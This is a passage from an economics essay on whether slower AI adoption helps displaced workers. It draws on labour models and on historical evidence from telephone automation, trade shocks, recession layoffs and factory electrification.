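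When Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to the American economy since 1980, the best policy lengthens the half-life of automation, the time it takes to get halfway, from 16 years to 22. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of a 0.80% rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19%, later generations lose 0.08%, and society gains 0.20% overall. The size of the benefit is very uncertain. The working-paper version, *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022), put the overall gain at 4%, twenty times as much. Even under the smaller estimate, the government would have to give automated workers about $19,000 each to help them as much by topping up their wages.

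This argument may apply less to AI than to industrial robots. As Beraja and Zorzi point out, AI that works with language tends to affect skilled, better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. The entry-level office workers whom Amodei worries about could be an exception, since few people have much saved early in their careers. The benefit of slowing down was also larger when Beraja and Zorzi assumed that the wages of workers whose jobs were automated and those of other workers would diverge faster than they did after 1980.

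Older workers may also be unable to learn the skills that a new technology requires, however long they have. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares how American men moved into new kinds of work after the manufacturing innovations of the early 1900s and after the spread of computing from 1980. In the early 1900s, older and younger workers moved into factory occupations quickly and to a similar extent. After 1980, wages in computing-intensive occupations rose fast relative to other occupations, but relative employment didn't rise until after 2000. Nearly all of that rise came from workers under 30.

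Their explanation is that factory work in 1900 involved tasks similar to those in other jobs, while the occupations that benefited most from computing needed quite different skills. When skills don't transfer, the workforce changes mainly as young people enter it and older people retire. In their model, about one thirty-sixth of the workforce turns over each year. At that rate, a third would turn over during Levy Yeyati's 14.6-year slow path, but only about a ninth during the 4.4-year fast path.

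If the work AI creates is as unfamiliar to today's workers as computing was in 1980, much of the workforce's adjustment could come from retirement and recruitment in a slow transition, but very little in a fast one. This would be true even if governments did nothing. Spending more on retraining older workers would then also achieve less than the queue model suggests.

### What the models assume

Levy Yeyati's comparison assumes that both paths end with the same amount of automation. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of speed, but AI will probably be able to do more work in fifteen years than in four. A slow transition could therefore displace more people in total, even if it displaces fewer in any one year. It could also displace fewer in total, if firms use the time to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. The result is sensitive to the final amount of automation.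 If AI eventually automates 25% of work instead of 35%, the productivity gain that the fast path needs to break even in welfare falls from 7.2% to 3.8%. If it automates 45%, the required gain rises to 9.9%.

The model also assumes that workers lose their jobs when their work is automated. A firm may instead stop replacing people who leave. Its existing staff then don't have to wait for new jobs, but there are fewer openings for young people and for workers whom other firms have displaced.

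Capacity is the weakest part of the evidence. Levy Yeyati chose a range of values for it rather than estimating it from data. The main scenario's 2.6% would mean 2.6 million people a year in a country with 100 million workers. This has to cover every route back into work, including the many people who find a new job without formal training, so the number of places on government courses is a poor guide to it. If the true capacity is twice as high, the welfare threshold falls from 7.2% to 3.4%, and the case for slowness is much weaker. If it is half as high, the threshold rises to 9.0%. But at the lowest capacity in the paper, the threshold falls back to 7.6%, because so many workers give up even when change is slow that faster change does less additional harm.

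Capacity can also grow. If it grows by 5% a year, the threshold falls to 6.5%. With the same growth, a five-year delay would also help, because the system would be about 28% larger when the job losses began. The current retraining numbers are relevant to whether governments and employers have used the time to expand capacity.

Levy Yeyati also chose the formula for how retraining slows as the queue grows. Another formula with the same ceiling gives nearly the same threshold, 7.4%, so the exact formula seems to matter less than the existence of a ceiling. If the number of people getting through always rose in proportion to the queue, nobody would delay anyone else, and this externality, the main reason for preferring a slow path, would disappear. Workers would still need time to retrain, and a rush of them would still push down wages in the jobs they moved to.

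The workers in the model have perfect foresight, so they know how long the queue will become, when it will clear and what they will earn afterwards. Real workers may underestimate the wait and spend years trying to return to work before giving up, or overestimate it and retire from a queue that was about to clear. It's hard to say whether assuming perfect foresight makes the model's estimate too high or too low. The assumption matters more for the benefits of a later start in Lehr and Restrepo's model, where workers can save and move only if they know about the change in advance.

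Finally, the logistic curve is smooth. Levy Yeyati allows individual firms to switch suddenly but assumes they do so at different times, so that the total changes gradually. If many firms switched together, a transition that took fifteen years on average could include two years as bad as the fast path. The later question of whether unused capability comes into use suddenly depends partly on whether this assumption holds.

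### What slowness gives up

The slow path delays the benefits of AI as well as the job losses. Under the logistic equation, the remaining productivity gains take an average of about eight and a half years to arrive on the slow path and two and a half on the fast one. If AI eventually raises productivity by 9%, the six-year delay costs more than half of one year's output, before discounting future income.

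To judge whether the faster path is worth its costs, Levy Yeyati compares the break-even gains with three estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Two come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which in 2024 projected effects on annual growth that add up to between 4.1% and 9.4% over ten years. The third, 1.4%, is based on the working hours that generative AI users report saving.

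| | Break-even gain in welfare | Would the fast path be worth it at 4.1%? | At 9.4%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the capacity | 3.4% | Yes | Yes |
| Main scenario | 7.2% | No | Yes |
| Half the capacity | 9.0% | No | Yes |

With the higher OECD estimate, the fast path is better for welfare at every level of capacity in the paper, even though it pushes more than three times as many people out of the labour force in the main scenario. It still falls short on market output in the main scenario, where it needs a 12.0% gain. With the 1.4% estimate, it falls short on both measures throughout.

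The OECD estimates may be too low for a transition of this size. They cover ten years of growth, while in the model AI displaces nearly a third of the workforce. Labour's share of output in the model is 60%, so employing those workers costs about 19% of output. If AI could do the same work for 40% less, including the cost of reorganising firms around it, the saving would be about 7.6% of output, slightly more than the welfare threshold. If AI were 65% cheaper, the saving would exceed the output threshold too. AI that could replace so many people might well be that much cheaper. This rough calculation suggests that the more capable AI turns out to be, the harder it is to argue that society as a whole is better off with slow uptake.

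But the people who gain from the fast path are mostly not the ones who lose their jobs. Levy Yeyati's welfare measure gives displaced workers no extra weight when it adds up gains and losses, so a transition can pass the test while leaving 8% of the workforce permanently out of work. Governments could in principle take the faster path and compensate the workers who lose their jobs. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, the government would have no reason to tax automation if it could direct payments to exactly the workers automation harmed. In practice, it is difficult to tell whether someone lost a job to a machine or for some other reason.

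Slower automation also leaves some people worse off, as Beraja and Zorzi's figures for other workers and later generations show. Asriyan (2026) models another case, in which firms automate junior work. Earnings shift to later in people's careers, so fewer people enter professions that take years to learn, and experienced workers become scarce. Workers who are already experienced then earn more without having gone through the period of low junior wages. Any policy that prevented the overall losses to workers would harm some workers, including these experienced ones.

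It also matters whether the technology or the workforce is slow to change. In the model of Adão and colleagues, the technology improves all at once and the workforce takes decades to catch up. The delay makes the technology less valuable to the people alive when it arrives, because consumption rises later and much of the benefit goes to future generations. Workers who were alive before the computing transition could expect to miss about half of the adjustment. If firms are slow to use AI because few people have the right skills, the slowness is partly a sign that society is adapting badly.

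Lehr and Restrepo found that if automation technology had improved at a 50% slower rate, welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even with no tax on automation in place. This is consistent with their case for a temporary tax, because a tax mainly discourages firms from automating where they would save very little, and it raises money that the government can give to households. Slower technical progress makes every use of the technology more expensive and raises no money.

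The frictions that slow AI uptake fall somewhere between the two. In the adoption model of Bick and colleagues, a worker uses AI when the gain exceeds the cost of adopting it, so a higher cost delays the least valuable uses first, as a tax would. But a firm that spends a year sorting out its records uses up that time and money, whereas a tax transfers money to someone else. Other frictions delay uses regardless of their value. A hospital that can't settle who would be liable for an AI system's mistakes may hold back its most valuable use along with the trivial ones. Displaced workers can still benefit from this kind of delay, but society loses more from it than from a delay designed by a government.

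## What happened to workers in gradual and in sudden job loss

The models of pace predict that a displaced worker loses less when fewer people lose their jobs at the same time. Nobody has tested this by automating the same work at two different speeds, but economists have followed workers through occupations that shrank over decades, telephone exchanges that switched to machines overnight, mass layoffs and surges of imports. The results mostly fit the prediction, though pace explains only part of what workers lost.

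### Swedish occupations that shrank over a generation

The most detailed evidence on gradual decline comes from Sweden. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed about 877,000 workers who were aged 25 to 36 in 1985. They added up each person's earnings from 1986 to 2013 to see how much worse people did if their 1985 occupation later shrank. They counted an occupation as shrinking if it lost more than a quarter of its jobs in the United States, where records describe small occupations in more detail. These occupations, which included typists, switchboard operators, machine fitters and seamstresses, accounted for 13% of Swedish employees in 1985.

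Workers in shrinking occupations lost about 5% of their earnings over the 28 years, and about six months of employment, compared with people of the same sex, age, education, county and 1985 earnings whose occupations did not shrink in this way. Restricting the comparison further, to people in similar occupations and industries, reduced the losses to about 2% of earnings and two months of employment. This narrower comparison is more careful, but it also captures a milder decline, because employment in the shrinking occupations fell by about a fifth relative to the others, rather than by about a third. Both sets of loss estimates probably overstate the harm, because the workers in the comparison group are likely to have gained from the same technologies.

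Losses were small mainly because people changed occupations. By 2013, only 29% of the whole sample still worked in their 1985 occupation. Compared with otherwise similar workers, those who started in a shrinking occupation were about 11 percentage points less likely to still work in it, but only very slightly more likely ever to register as unemployed. Edin and colleagues think employers managed much of the decline by hiring fewer newcomers and letting people retire.

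The lowest-paid third of workers in each occupation fared much worse than average, losing 8–11% of their earnings and more than a year of employment. A simple economic model predicts the opposite. If typists could become cashiers at no cost, the best typists would lose the most, because few of them would also be the best cashiers, while the worst typists would have little to lose. The Swedish pattern makes sense if changing jobs is costly, especially for people who are less productive in their new work, perhaps because they take longer to find a new job.

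Although this decline was slow, the gap in annual earnings widened during the recessions of the 1990s and late 2000s. Similarly, routine jobs in the United States disappeared mostly in recessions.

Swedish institutions may have helped, since the country spends heavily on retraining and its unions have generally welcomed new technology. But an earlier version of the study found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though those estimates were less precise.

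### Telephone operators

American telephone companies replaced their operators slowly across the country but suddenly in each city. Inventors developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, and AT&T, which ran most of the network, took nearly a century to automate it (Feigenbaum and Gross 2021, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*). About 32% of the telephones in AT&T's system had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940. But at each exchange, engineers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment within minutes.

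The slow national rollout therefore delayed the change for many operators but did not make it more gradual. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924. Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in March 1939. Operators in Lowell had fourteen more years in the job, and then the change was as abrupt as it had been in Lawrence. They did get some warning, because preparing an exchange usually took two or three years.

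In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used the staggered timing to measure what happened to operators between 1920 and 1940. They studied cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. Women are hard to follow between censuses because most changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had compiled online. They compared each operator with other working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood, then compared that difference between cities that had switched and cities that had not.

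Ten years after the first census, operators whose city had switched were about 4 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Among those who had been over 25, the gap was about 7 points. The women who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have been in, and roughly one in ten had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch. The effect on employment was smaller and less certain for younger operators, many of whom would have left the job soon anyway. Turnover in the occupation was as high as 40% a year.

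The young women who came after them did much better. The switch cut the number of young operators by 50–80% and removed almost 2% of the jobs held by white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group that AT&T mainly hired. But the share of this group in work did not detectably fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such workers locally before, and more became waitresses. Their occupations paid about 1% less on average. The employment result is uncertain, because its margin of error includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs.

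Young women's employment did fall after a switch in places where the Great Depression was most severe. A city that switched late could therefore be worse off than one that switched early, if the late switch came when few other employers were hiring.

### Layoffs in booms and recessions

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) comes closer to isolating the effect of many people losing their jobs at once, because it compares the same kind of job loss in good and bad years. It uses American Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. Its main sample is men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years with an employer of 50 or more people and lost their jobs between 1980 and 2005 as the firm shrank by at least 30%. It compares them with similar men who stayed with their employers in the year of the job loss and the next two years.

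On average, the men who lost their jobs earned 11.9% less over the next twenty years than they would have otherwise, with later earnings discounted at 5% a year. The loss was 11.0% for men who lost their jobs in expansions and 18.6% for those who lost them in recessions. It ranged from 9.9% for jobs lost when unemployment was below 5% to 19.8% for jobs lost when it was 8% or more. Ten to twenty years later, men who had lost their jobs in recessions still earned 15–20% less, and those who had lost them in expansions earned about 10% less.

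This is evidence that how much a worker loses depends on how many others are looking for work. Losing a job in an expansion instead of a recession reduced the loss in pay by about two-fifths, but the rest remained even though the economy was growing. Death rates also rose by as much as 100% in the short term among men who lost stable jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s, according to research described by Davis and von Wachter.

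A recession is an imperfect stand-in for rapid automation. In a recession, spending falls and employers across the economy cut hiring, so displaced workers compete with more people for fewer vacancies. Rapid automation could raise output and create vacancies while it destroys jobs. The penalty for losing a job when many others do would then be smaller than in these records. The penalty could also be larger if AI could do most of the jobs that displaced workers would normally move into.

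Most layoffs are much less costly than those in the study. American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and many of them, perhaps most, lost little. The yearly limit on re-employment in Levy Yeyati's main scenario therefore looks far too low for people who can do the same work for another employer, but more plausible for people who need a new occupation.

The Swedish loss of 2–5% and the American loss of 11–19% cover different groups, so the slower pace in Sweden may not explain the gap. The Swedish figure averages over everyone who started in a shrinking occupation, including people who never lost a job, while the American figure covers only people who did. Suppose one in four workers in a shrinking occupation loses a job and 12% of future earnings with it, and the others lose nothing. The average loss across the occupation is then 3%, within the Swedish range, even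 though each laid-off worker's loss is within the American range. So a gradual decline may help mainly by causing fewer layoffs, and do less for workers who are still laid off.

### When a whole place loses its industry

Imports from China hit American factory towns in the 1990s and 2000s. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) compared local labour markets from 2000 to 2019 by how heavily their industries competed with Chinese goods. They estimate that this competition lowered the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, more than half of the total fall. The fall in the share of people with any job was 86% as large, so other local employers made up for little of the loss.

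Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but its effects on employment and income were still present in 2019. Few people left the affected areas, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39. Government payments replaced only a small part of the lost income. The damage was worse in places that had few university graduates or depended on a narrow set of industries.

The surge resembled the release of an overhang. China had a huge supply of labour that it used badly, and it had banned some foreign technologies that could have made that labour more productive. Once reforms removed these barriers, workers moved from farms to cities and from state firms to private ones, and manufacturing output per worker grew 8% a year between 1998 and 2007. China's manufactured exports grew more than 8 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's between 1991 and 2010, but slightly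 more slowly after 2010, partly because China had already made the easiest gains.

Still, the surge lasted almost twenty years, not much less than the 28 years of the Swedish study. The two cases differ at least as much in where the losses fell as in how fast they came. Typists worked in every Swedish town, usually alongside people whose jobs were safe, whereas furniture makers were concentrated in places such as North Hickory, North Carolina, where the shops and landlords depended on their wages. A slow pace evidently doesn't do much for a place with few other sources of work. In the American coal-mining areas that Autor and colleagues also looked at, employment was still depressed more than 25 years after the industry began to decline in 1980.

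These comparisons between places cannot establish how much the country as a whole lost. AEI's *You Autor Know* argues that many people have misread the research on this point. A town can fall behind others while the nation gains. Hanson, in an interview about *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, said that nothing in the paper challenges the idea that free trade raises national output. But the paper also finds that average real incomes fell outright in a substantial number of areas, even with generous estimates of how much cheaper goods helped consumers.

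Brazil cut its tariffs steeply in the early 1990s. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Trade Liberalization and Regional Dynamics*, compared regions where local industries lost a lot of protection with regions where they lost little. The gap in earnings grew over time, and the effect on earnings in formal jobs was three times as large after twenty years as after ten. Economists would normally expect the gap to narrow as people left the regions that were doing badly.

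Dix-Carneiro and Kovak attribute this to employers, who continued to adjust long after the tariffs fell. Few workers moved away. Firms gradually invested less in the affected regions, and the remaining firms lost the advantages of having other businesses nearby, so demand for labour kept falling. Anyone who assessed the reform after ten years would have seen about a third of its eventual effect on regional earnings.

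This complicates Lehr and Restrepo's case for gradual reform. In regions like those in Brazil, a slower change would give firms as well as workers more time to leave. The Brazilian study does not show whether a slower reform would have been better or worse, because every region followed the same national timetable.

Comparisons between these studies cannot isolate the effect of speed. A Swedish typist and a furniture maker in North Carolina differed in the help their governments offered, in how many of their neighbours lost work, and in whether a machine or a foreign factory replaced them. Comparing layoffs in booms and recessions avoids more of these differences, because the workers are similar and live in the same country, but the state of the economy changes along with the number of layoffs.

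### Who gains from a slower pace

Young people gain the most from a slow decline, because they can choose other work before they have invested in a shrinking occupation. Women who might have become telephone operators did this, but they could because similar jobs, in typing and secretarial work, were growing. If AI takes over typing, bookkeeping and customer service at about the same time, new entrants may lose both their first choice and their alternatives. They also need to know which work is declining, and Britain's hand-loom weavers often did not.

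People close to retirement can gain too, provided the change is slow enough for them to leave first. Swedes who were 49 to 60 in 1985 lost less than younger workers, probably because most of them retired before the decline had gone far. Those who lose a job at that age do badly whenever it happens, as Davis and von Wachter found when they broke down their results by age and sex:

| Workers who lost their jobs | Share of future earnings lost, in an expansion | In a recession |
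|---|---|---|
| Men aged 21–30 | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| Men aged 31–40 | 6.5% | 16.0% |
| Men aged 41–50 | 15.1% | 21.9% |
| Men aged 51–60 | 23.1% | 31.1% |
| Women aged 21–50 | 9.5% | 20.6% |

The figures for men over 40 cover only the ten or fifteen years after the layoff, so they are not strictly comparable with the others, but the two columns can still be compared within each age group. A recession nearly tripled the loss for men in their twenties but raised it by less than half for men in their forties. So avoiding a crowded labour market matters most to young workers, who recover fairly well in good times. Older workers lose a lot either way, probably because much of their pay reflects experience that other employers value less.

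Mid-career workers don't always fare worse than younger ones. Swedes aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost between 1.5% and 6% of their earnings, depending on the comparison, about the same as the younger group. In both groups, the people who had earned least within their occupation lost the most employment. The workers helped least by a slow pace are therefore likely to be those in mid-career with few skills that another occupation would pay for. Even on Levy Yeyati's slow path, most of the change would happen before a 45-year-old reached retirement. Such a worker may lose the job a few years later than on the fast path and face less competition for the next one, but would still have to start again in an unfamiliar occupation, at an older age.

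## Electricity: what was done during forty years of slow uptake

American factories took longer to electrify than firms take to automate, even on Levy Yeyati's slow path of about fifteen years. In Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing*, electric motors made up about 12% of factory power capacity in 1904 and 78% in 1929. The first factory motor probably started running in 1883. If slow uptake gives societies time to adapt, Americans had a whole working life to do so before motors were in general use.

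Economists also think electricity resembles AI in how it raises productivity. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electricity. Productivity gains from the light bulb stopped growing once every workplace had one, but gains from the dynamo, a general-purpose technology, kept growing. Baily and colleagues liken generative AI to the dynamo, and they expect firms to take a long time to integrate it.

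### From one engine to a motor on every machine

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories distributed power before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. In a large plant, workers had to align, tighten and oil thousands of feet of shafts and belts.

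At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The mill could now get its power from a dam upriver.

In the 1890s, some manufacturers began to use group drive, in which one motor drives a group of machines through a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors in about 40 workshops, and managers could shut down one workshop while the others kept running. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20–25%. But fuel was usually only 0.5–3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

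The larger gains came from unit drive, which puts a motor on each machine and needs no shafts. It required five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But manufacturers could now arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer had to double back. They could also run cranes overhead and put lights and skylights where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, summarised reports that output often rose by 20–30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Satisfied manufacturers were probably more eager to report their results than disappointed ones. Still, the superintendent of one locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

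| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power capacity | Typical arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | A motor turning the old shafts |
| 1899 | Under 5% | Group drive in some new factories |
| 1909 | 25% | Group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive |

Nobody collected full statistics on how factories arranged their motors. Devine inferred the dates for unit drive from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of electric utilities.

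### Why manufacturers waited

The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in his essay "The Dynamo and the Computer", where he used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), David and Gavin Wright attribute the delay largely to old factories that still worked. A manufacturer with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it, and adding motors to a building designed around shafts brought only part of the benefit.

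Factory records from North Carolina fit this explanation. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, followed the state's cotton mills from 1905, when 5% used electricity, to 1926, when 83% did. Mills that electrified raised output per worker by about 10% compared with those that did not. Extra machinery and power explain little of the increase, so Damron attributes it to rearranging the factory. Mills that ran entirely on electricity were also considerably more productive than those that combined it with steam or water, although better-run mills may have been more likely to convert completely.

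*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) challenges the idea that reorganisation takes decades. It compares industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, in large urban counties in the United States from 1890 to 1940. In counties within 70 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant, the power-intensive industries were already pulling ahead in productivity by 1900. They also changed their machinery and mix of workers within about ten years of electricity's arrival. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, the long national delay reappeared.

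Most manufacturers were therefore waiting in large part for cheap power. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, and utilities did not supply the majority until 1919. Damron also finds that corporations were more likely to electrify than individual owners or partnerships, mainly because they had more capital. These causes of delay are much weaker for AI, which most firms can already buy over the internet without building anything. The North Carolina mills give some reason to expect that firms will be slow to reorganise around AI, but the counties near hydroelectric plants suggest that reorganising could take about a decade once the technology is cheap and clearly useful.

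### The surge of the 1920s

David and Wright measure productivity as output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. By this measure, productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was evidently only one cause of the American productivity surge, because the labour market changed at the same time. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' real hourly pay was 50–70% higher than ten years before. Employers had a strong reason to save labour just as new factories made it easier to do so. Damron cites estimates that electrification accounts for between a quarter and a half of manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. Ristuccia and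 Solomou, in *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, compared five industrial countries and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power. David and Wright found accelerations in Britain and Japan, but the British one was much smaller than the American.

Electric motors spread through American factories over more than forty years, but much of the change in how many workers factories needed came in the last ten. Between 1909 and 1919, the hours worked in manufacturing rose by about a quarter. Between 1919 and 1929, they fell by about 5%, while output rose by 64%. Even when a technology spreads gradually, its effects on work can arrive quickly if they depend on a redesign that many firms carry out at about the same time.

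### Safety rules

Early wiring caused fires, and insurers, who had to pay for the damage, began writing rules for electrical installations in the early 1880s. In 1894, William Merrill, an electrician who had inspected wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, founded the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. In 1897, insurers, engineers and other groups agreed on a single National Electrical Code to replace several conflicting sets of rules.

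Nobody would have made these changes without electricity, but slow uptake also helped. Motors still made up less than 5% of factory power capacity when the code appeared, so most factories installed them afterward. If manufacturers had electrified in the 1880s, many more buildings would have had dangerous wiring before anyone knew how to prevent the fires. But the code took only about fifteen years to develop, and the people who wrote it worked for businesses that lost money whenever a building burned down. Harms to people with less influence may not get the same attention.

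Some of the danger also disappeared because the technology improved and manufacturers used more of it. Early direct-current motors gave off sparks, a serious hazard in textile mills full of lint, but later induction motors did not. Electric drive also eliminated the belt holes in floors and walls, through which fire could spread. Many manufacturers paid lower fire insurance premiums after they installed group drive. Slower uptake would have left these factories exposed to the older fire risk for longer.

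### Utility regulation

A city usually had room for only one profitable electricity network, so customers needed protection from monopoly prices. Many states set up commissions to regulate utilities from 1907 onwards. Electricity prompted this change as well, and the slow growth of the networks gave states time to copy their existing model of railway regulation.

However, the new rules also helped end the period of slow uptake. David and Wright explain that utilities largely escaped regulation by town and city governments, which made it easier for holding companies to raise money for large regional networks. From about 1914 to 1917, state-regulated utilities' prices fell substantially in real terms, and factories switched to purchased power. In this case, uptake had been slow partly because institutions had not yet adapted. The adaptation was also incomplete. Many of the holding companies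 were heavily indebted, and some collapsed after the stock market crash of 1929, but Congress did not restrict them until 1935.

### High schools

American education changed far more than safety rules or utility regulation did. About 9% of young Americans graduated from high school in 1910, and about half did in 1940. The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz, whose research David and Wright discuss, found that these graduates were well suited to the manufacturing technologies of the period. David and Wright concluded from the same data that schools were not teaching the particular skills that electrified factories required. A diploma was instead a sign that someone could read, do arithmetic, learn one routine after another and work reliably. Employers wanted these qualities because one careless worker could now disrupt a whole line of machines.

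Electricity probably explains little of the expansion of high schools. Reformers had begun to improve secondary schools well before factories adopted unit drive. High schools also spread early in farming states such as Iowa and Nebraska, which had few factories and where hardly any farms had electricity. Employers did have some influence, because parents became more willing to pay for schools when employers began to ask for diplomas.

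Slow uptake was still useful because the graduates were there by the time factories needed them. A manufacturer who redesigned a plant in 1900 would have found few to hire. This benefit depended on coincidence, since Americans were building schools for other reasons while factories were slow to electrify.

Britain had more time to adapt than the United States but used it less well. It built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, well after American utilities had connected their industrial districts. David and Wright describe the 1920s as a missed opportunity for British education, in which the old apprenticeships declined and no new technical schooling replaced them. British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, faster than before the First World War but well below the American rate in the 1920s. Poor training is only one of many possible reasons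 for the gap with the United States. Others include an overvalued pound and the loss of export markets.

Britain also lost some of the extra time its late start had given it, because it electrified faster once it began. British factories had roughly caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, and by 1930 Japan had gone further than the United States. Manufacturers in both countries could copy a working system without repeating its developers' mistakes. Industries that adopt AI late may also be able to copy working systems, which would let them move faster once they start.

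### What happened to workers

Damron cites earlier research showing that electrification raised demand for clerical and manual jobs but reduced it for skilled blue-collar ones. Fiszbein and colleagues find a similar pattern in the counties they studied, where the share of mid-skilled craftsmen in electricity-intensive industries fell and the share of low-skilled production workers rose. Output and employment both grew where firms were small, but where firms were large, productivity rose and employment did not.

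In the North Carolina cotton mills, pay rose after electrification by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and 3.5% for the best-paid women, and did not change for the lowest-paid. In other industries, electrified factories paid about 16% more on average than factories without electricity, but they also produced over 30% more per worker, so a smaller share of the proceeds went to wages. The 16% pay gap shrank when Damron compared the same factories over time. These comparisons follow factories and industries, not individuals, so they can't show what happened to craftsmen whose skills were no longer in demand.

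Many people did have other work to move into. In *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, Gaggl, Gray and colleagues used the spread of high-voltage power lines to study American employment from 1910 to 1940. They estimate that electrification accounts for more than half of the national increase in machine operatives and more than a quarter of the fall in the number of farmers. The change was easier because other work was expanding, as it was for the young women who became typists when telephone exchanges went automatic.

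Electrification brought more labour conflict in Sweden, but not because workers were trying to keep electricity out. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) compares parishes that received electricity at different times in the early twentieth century, using the fact that the network grew outwards from hydroelectric plants. The study covered 2,487 parishes and separated offensive strikes, which demanded improvements such as higher wages, from defensive strikes, which resisted wage cuts or worse conditions (VoxEU, *Electricity adoption, technological change, and social conflict*). Strikes became more frequent after electricity arrived, but they were mostly offensive and most common in industries where demand for labour was growing.

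Swedish workers therefore seem to have struck because they had more bargaining power. Strikes are a poor measure of harm to people who have lost their jobs, because those people have no work to withhold. The comparison is also between places that electrified earlier and later, so it cannot show whether a faster national rollout would have caused more resistance.

### What decades of delay did not produce

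Only about 10% of American farms had electricity in 1930, when it already provided almost 80% of factory power. Private utilities could earn more from a city street than from miles of wire to a few scattered farmhouses. Most farm families had to wait for the federal government, which set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to lend money for rural lines. They gained little from the wait, and spent those years pumping water by hand and reading by oil lamp. The government ended the wait by changing who paid for the lines, which it could have done much earlier.

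The US Congress did not create federal unemployment insurance until 1935, after unemployment had reached about a quarter of the workforce during the Depression. Factories had needed fewer workers for the same output throughout the 1920s, and almost none of the workers who lost their jobs could claim unemployment benefits from the state. Electrification did not cause the Depression, so the law was hardly a delayed response to electrification. But people have this sort of general protection in mind when they say that slow uptake gives governments time to prepare, and forty years of gradual electrification did not bring it about. Britain introduced unemployment insurance in 1911, before most of its factories had electrified, so politics mattered more than how much time governments had to prepare.

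The electrical code is the best evidence that people use the time that slow uptake gives them. It addressed a visible harm and had the support of businesses that were paying for the damage. The delay helped people whose jobs were at risk mainly because schools and other kinds of employment were growing for separate reasons. Anyone who expects slow uptake to protect workers from AI would need to point to something similar that is growing now.

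### How much unused capability there was

The electrical technology available to manufacturers in 1900 was still unfinished. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower had existed only since 1885. The alternating-current induction motor, which was cheaper and simpler, went on sale in 1892, but it ran poorly at varying speeds. Toolmakers were still designing most machines for belts and pulleys. In 1904, one engineer called for a complete redesign of machine tools around the motor, and a 1928 textbook described built-in motors as only a trend. Steam turbines, which made large power stations much cheaper to run, did not become the main type of generating engine until about 1917.

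Much of what factories used in the 1920s had not existed twenty years earlier, or had been too expensive for most of them. The uptake lag was forty years counting from the first motor, but much shorter counting from the arrival of the cheap power and purpose-built machines that made unit drive worthwhile. The gap between what factories could use and what they did use was therefore small at any one time. AI capability is growing much faster, so a lag of even a few years could leave a larger gap than electrification did.

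Critics raised a similar objection to comparing electricity with computers, arguing that computers improved too quickly for the comparison to be useful. David and Wright reply that the prices of computing and of purchased electricity fell in ways that make the two cases comparable. They also think that how fast a technology transforms production depends on how hard it is to change everything around it. That may well be true of AI, and if so, firms could take decades to reorganise. But slow reorganisation combined with fast technical progress would make an overhang large. American factories had a fairly small overhang, and most of their productivity surge still came in a single decade.

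## Computing and the internet: slow uptake with sudden losses

American firms had been buying computers for about thirty years when the economist Robert Solow remarked, in 1987, that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth had slowed in the early 1970s and stayed slow while computers spread. Between 1995 and 2004, output per hour in American business grew by about 3% a year, roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades, before growth slowed again. As with factory electrification, about ten years of rapid growth followed a long delay.

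Computers spread gradually, but job losses often came in bursts, because they depended on recessions and new competitors at least as much as on how many firms had bought computers.

### The productivity J-curve

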